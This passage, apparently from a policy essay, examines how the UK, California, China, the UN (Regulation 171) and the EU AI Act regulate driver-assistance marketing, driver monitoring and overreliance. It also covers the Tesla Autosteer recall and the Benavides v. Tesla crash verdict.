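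Parliament let the government choose the terms and decide when these sections would start. The government laid its list before Parliament on 7 July 2026, and it takes effect on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. In December 2026, a company can still call a Level 2 car "self-driving" without committing the section 78 offence, though general consumer law may forbid it.

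Connected Automated Driving's *New regulation to protect terms used to describe self-driving vehicles* lists the eight protected terms: "automated", "automated driving", "autonomous", "autonomous driving", "drive autonomously", "drive itself", "driverless" and "self-driving". The government left "robotaxi" and "AI driver" to the broader offence in section 79. According to Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026), one of the government's aims is to stop drivers relying too heavily on automated features.

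Section 79 comes closer to regulating trust than section 78 does, because the offence depends on what people are likely to believe. Courts must assume that an unauthorised vehicle can't drive itself safely and legally, so a manufacturer can't defend its advertisement by proving that the car drives well. This makes sense for a Level 2 car, whose driver must always watch the road. But the offence covers only the mistaken belief that a car can drive itself safely and legally. A driver may know that she must supervise her car and still wrongly expect it to brake for a stopped vehicle at motorway speed.

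In December 2025, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted a judge's conclusion that Tesla had used the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleadingly, as it announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days, but the DMV instead gave the company time to change its marketing. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) gives the deadline as 60 days, while ClickOrlando's *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state* (2026) gives 90.

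On 17 February 2026 the DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and would keep its licences. Tesla had already changed the term "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver must supervise the system.

That change may not be enough in Great Britain. From January 2027 "self-driving" will be a restricted term, and adding "supervised" doesn't lift the restriction. A company can defend itself by proving that nobody could reasonably have taken the term to refer to automation, but that would be hard to prove for a system that steers. "Autopilot" is not on the British list, so a prosecutor would have to show under section 79 that it was likely to confuse people.

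Reuters reported in April 2025 that China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had told carmakers not to use the terms "autonomous driving" or "smart driving" to advertise driver assistance, and to get approval before sending software updates for these systems to customers' cars. The approval requirement may do more to keep drivers' trust calibrated than the ban on terms, because an update can change how a car behaves after its driver has learned what to expect.

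There is some evidence that a driver-assistance system's name affects what people think is safe to do while using it. In a 2019 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, 48 per cent of people asked about "Autopilot", Tesla's system, thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it. For each of four other systems' names, the figure was 33 per cent or less. Some of those people had probably heard about Teslas, so the difference may partly reflect the company's reputation. The survey also measured beliefs about a name, which people may change once they start driving the car, so it can't show whether owners would watch the road more if Tesla renamed the system.

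### Keeping drivers attentive

In much of the world, an authority must approve a vehicle's design before the manufacturer can sell it, a procedure called type approval. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the conditions for approving Level 2 systems. It has been in force since 22 September 2024 and applies in the EU but not in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

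The regulation's introduction says, much as Bainbridge did, that the better the system is, the more likely drivers are to trust it to work every time and the less they supervise it. The regulation therefore requires the system to be off whenever the driver starts the car, and to come on only if the driver deliberately activates it. The imaginary driver who had left her system on since collecting the car would have to decide on every trip whether to turn it on, though she still might not think about whether it could fail.

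The car must also monitor the driver's hands and eyes. At speeds above 10 km/h, it must prompt her to put her hands back on the wheel after they have been off it for five seconds, or up to ten if it can confirm that she is watching the road. If she looks away, it must respond within the times in this table. The distances assume a speed of 110 km/h.

| Time looking away | What the car must do | Distance travelled |
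|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask her to look at the road | 153 metres |
| 8 seconds | Repeat the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 244 metres |
| 13 seconds | Tell her to take control immediately | 397 metres |
| 18 seconds | Begin bringing itself to a safe stop | 550 metres |

These limits work better against long lapses, such as watching a video, than against a single badly timed glance. If a driver looked down just as a hazard appeared five seconds ahead, the first request could come at the moment of impact.

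Drivers can get around a time limit on looking away by repeatedly glancing back at the road. Ford's camera in the San Antonio crash also allowed five seconds, and a brief glance back reset the timer. Under Regulation 171, a look back counts only if it lasts at least 200 milliseconds. But a driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.5 seconds and back for 0.2 would still spend 96 per cent of her time looking elsewhere. The regulation therefore requires manufacturers to have a strategy for repeated short glances, such as demanding a longer look back. It does not specify how many glances are too many, so the approving authority has to judge whether the strategy is good enough.

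The regulation counts looking at the instrument panel as looking away. A driver who spent five seconds studying an explanation there, such as an uncertainty display, would get a request to look at the road, so manufacturers have good reason to keep such displays very simple or put them elsewhere.

If the car has begun an emergency stop more than once because the driver did not respond, the system must stay off until the driver restarts the car.

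UN negotiators have been changing how much driver-assistance rules rely on checking drivers' hands rather than their eyes. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) summarises adopted amendments that cover systems that start manoeuvres themselves or skip requests to hold the wheel. GlobalAutoRegs also reports an April 2026 proposal that would let cars skip those requests at up to 130 km/h on roads similar to motorways. When a working party adopted a further set of draft amendments in January 2026, Norway's representative welcomed its improvements to driver monitoring but, according to GlobalAutoRegs, warned that more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres started by the car might bring assistance too close to automated driving. His worry is reasonable because the two already feel alike to drivers.

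### The Tesla recall

The United States has no equivalent approval before sale, so its regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), mostly acts once cars are on the road. In December 2023, after an NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars because the controls on Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla sent a software update that made the alerts more prominent and could suspend Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

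NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024, after reviewing 956 crashes. It found that Tesla's driver monitoring was too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely, and that drivers expected the system to do more than it could. The agency was in effect describing overtrust, and it treated the car's failure to prevent the resulting misuse as a defect, without having to prove what each driver had believed.

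On the same day, the agency opened a review of whether the update had worked. Its reasons included crashes after the update and early results from its own tests. Tesla had also told the agency that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it.

Later crashes alone can't show that the update failed, because some would happen among two million cars even if the update had halved the risk. NHTSA would need to compare crashes per mile driven with Autosteer before and after the update, on similar roads. Even if that rate fell, it would be unclear whether drivers' reliance on Autosteer had improved, because the most careless drivers might have stopped using it when its alerts annoyed them, and then looked at their phones while steering by hand.

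### Whether monitoring changes behaviour

Experiments show that alerts can change where drivers look without always changing what they expect. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had people drive on a test track with highly reliable automation that needed supervision. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a bag of rubbish. Reminders had kept the drivers' hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, and they had been told about the system's limits, but 21 of the 76 still crashed while looking at the object.

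A monitoring camera would have classed these drivers as attentive. Victor and colleagues concluded that drivers have to see the hazard and also understand that they need to act. Regulation 171's drafters acknowledged that monitoring systems are currently "not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". A camera can detect that a driver is looking at a phone, but not that an attentive-looking driver wrongly expects the car to brake.

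Drivers also adapt to alerts. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for about a month. They learned to respond before the alerts escalated, but they also looked away from the road and did other things more often around the time of the alerts. The group was too small to show how common this is, and because every driver received alerts, the study can't show how attentive they would have been without them.

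An earlier IIHS study suggests that attention declines with use. It followed 20 drivers for a month, half of them in a Volvo that could steer itself. By the end, the Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement while using the steering system. Monitoring is therefore needed most after the first few weeks, when a driver is likely to have learned how to satisfy the monitoring system. A manufacturer that tests its alerts only on new users may miss this decline.

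### Information for people who use the system

Regulation 171 also sets some requirements for an explanation interface. The system must show the driver whether it is active, when a manoeuvre is under way and its next planned manoeuvre. It must also report failures and warn the driver when it detects that it is approaching its limits. It should give at least three seconds' notice of manoeuvres it starts itself, where possible. In Du and colleagues' experiment, the explanations that raised trust came seven seconds ahead, but the passengers did not have to decide whether to intervene.

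The required messages mainly cover what the car is doing and what comes next. They don't have to explain the car's actions or show the system's uncertainty, even though uncertainty displays have the best experimental evidence of helping drivers take over. Manufacturers must design messages to encourage drivers to understand the system's capabilities, but the regulation includes no test of whether drivers understand them.

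The system can warn only about limits that it detects. For any other known limit, the manufacturer must convince the approving authority that being unable to detect it does not make the system unsafe. The manufacturer must also provide free information about the system's capabilities and limitations in language that non-technical people can understand. Had this rule applied in Texas, it would probably have required Ford to explain that its cruise control did not slow for stopped vehicles at motorway speeds.

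Connected Automated Driving's *New DCAS regulation adopted by UNECE* reports that manufacturers must also communicate these limits online, in advertising and at dealerships. These messages may reach buyers who never open a manual. But according to the introduction to Regulation 171, neither the regulation nor the authority can guarantee that drivers will read and understand the material.

The EU AI Act deals more directly with overreliance, but its application to cars is limited. Article 13 requires developers of high-risk AI systems to give the organisations that use them information about the systems' capabilities, limits and accuracy. Article 14 requires developers to make human oversight possible. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, override or stop it, and remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or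 too much. Bloomfield and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for cases in which people do worse with a system than without it.

A health informatics study that Bloomfield and colleagues cite suggests that being aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. A warning about the bias could therefore satisfy part of Article 14 without improving anyone's decisions.

Articles 13 and 14 largely don't apply to type-approved cars, because Article 2 of the Act exempts systems covered by the EU's separate vehicle approval laws from most of its requirements. The European Commission must instead take the two articles into account when it writes new technical rules for vehicles. Even without the exemption, a private driver would gain little from Article 13, because it provides information to "deployers", a term that excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A robotaxi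 company would count as a deployer.

The articles do not yet bind developers of other high-risk systems either. They were due to apply to many of these systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in certain regulated products from 2 August 2027. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

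The UN has written separate rules for automated driving, where the user may stop watching the road. Its vehicle forum adopted them on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft regulation on 30 July. The regulation will become binding unless more than a fifth of those countries object within six months, so it is not yet in force as of December 2026.

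A parallel draft is meant to work in countries without type approval, including the United States. It requires the car to notify the user immediately whether an attempt to switch on automated driving has succeeded, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A driver who wrongly thinks the car has taken over may stop watching the road. Once automated driving is on, proposed guidance on the UN regulation calls for continuous information that is enough for the user to take over, GlobalAutoRegs reports, for example through coloured lighting or a change in the dashboard's colour. Such a signal can show whether the car or the user is driving but can't explain what is happening on the road.

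Under these rules, manufacturers must make a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* explains that negotiators relied more on this and on monitoring after sale than on fixed tests. The approach lets manufacturers tailor their evidence to very different vehicles. It also leaves each authority to decide how much evidence to require that users understand their responsibilities.

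### Liability after a crash

Courts can hold a manufacturer responsible even if no regulation specified what it should have done. The leading example is *Benavides v. Tesla*, which arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. Τα Νέα's *Kαμπάνα σε Tesla* (2026) reports that the driver of a Tesla Model S was using Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 100 km/h and hit a parked Chevrolet. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

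In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla 33 per cent of the responsibility for a fatal Model S crash and the driver 67 per cent. The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) that Tesla would pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Punitive damages make up about 82 per cent of the total, so the amount Tesla would pay depends much more on how the jury viewed its conduct than on its share of responsibility for the crash.

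A federal judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla took the case to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Tesla owes $43 million in compensation, so that limit would reduce its total bill from $243 million to about $172 million. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce also support Tesla, arguing that such verdicts could stifle innovation, as Kang (2026) reported in *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*.

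The two sides disagree about whether the driver overtrusted the car or was simply reckless. In September 2026, Benavides's estate and Angulo argued that the jury had enough evidence to conclude that Tesla had misled the driver about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla replied in November that the driver's recklessness caused the crash and that the car had no defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The verdict still stands, but the appeals court could reduce or overturn it.

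The jury's percentages divide legal responsibility. They do not measure how much Autopilot affected the driver's behaviour, which would require a comparison with people steering by hand. A jury can find a manufacturer partly responsible without that comparison, because a crash can have two causes and the manufacturer can be responsible for one of them.

Liability gives manufacturers a reason to prevent overtrust in ways that regulators did not foresee, but also a reason to collect evidence that they warned drivers, whether or not the warnings work. If courts accepted any clear warning as a defence, a manufacturer could protect itself with a message that most drivers dismissed without reading.

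### What manufacturers do not have to prove

None of these rules requires proof that users' trust is calibrated. Regulation 171 comes closest by requiring manufacturers to have strategies for avoiding overreliance. But manufacturers demonstrate these strategies by meeting the requirements for messages and monitoring, not by showing how much drivers rely on the car. A car could pass even if most of its drivers wrongly believed that it would stop for a broken-down vehicle.

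A regulator could test this on a closed track by having the car ignore a foam obstacle, with ordinary owners at the wheel who had already used the system for several weeks. If 300 drivers all took over in time, the regulator could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of such drivers would fail in that situation. A much smaller test could reveal a serious problem. If 28 per cent of drivers would crash, as in Victor and colleagues' experiments, the chance that 20 drivers would all avoid the obstacle is about one in 700.

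The test would also need to include harmless situations, so that a car couldn't pass just by making its drivers afraid to let it steer. It would measure reliance rather than trust, and only in the situations the regulator chose. Manufacturers might teach customers about only those situations, so the regulator would have to vary them. The regulator would also have to repeat the test after any software update that changed which hazards the car could handle.
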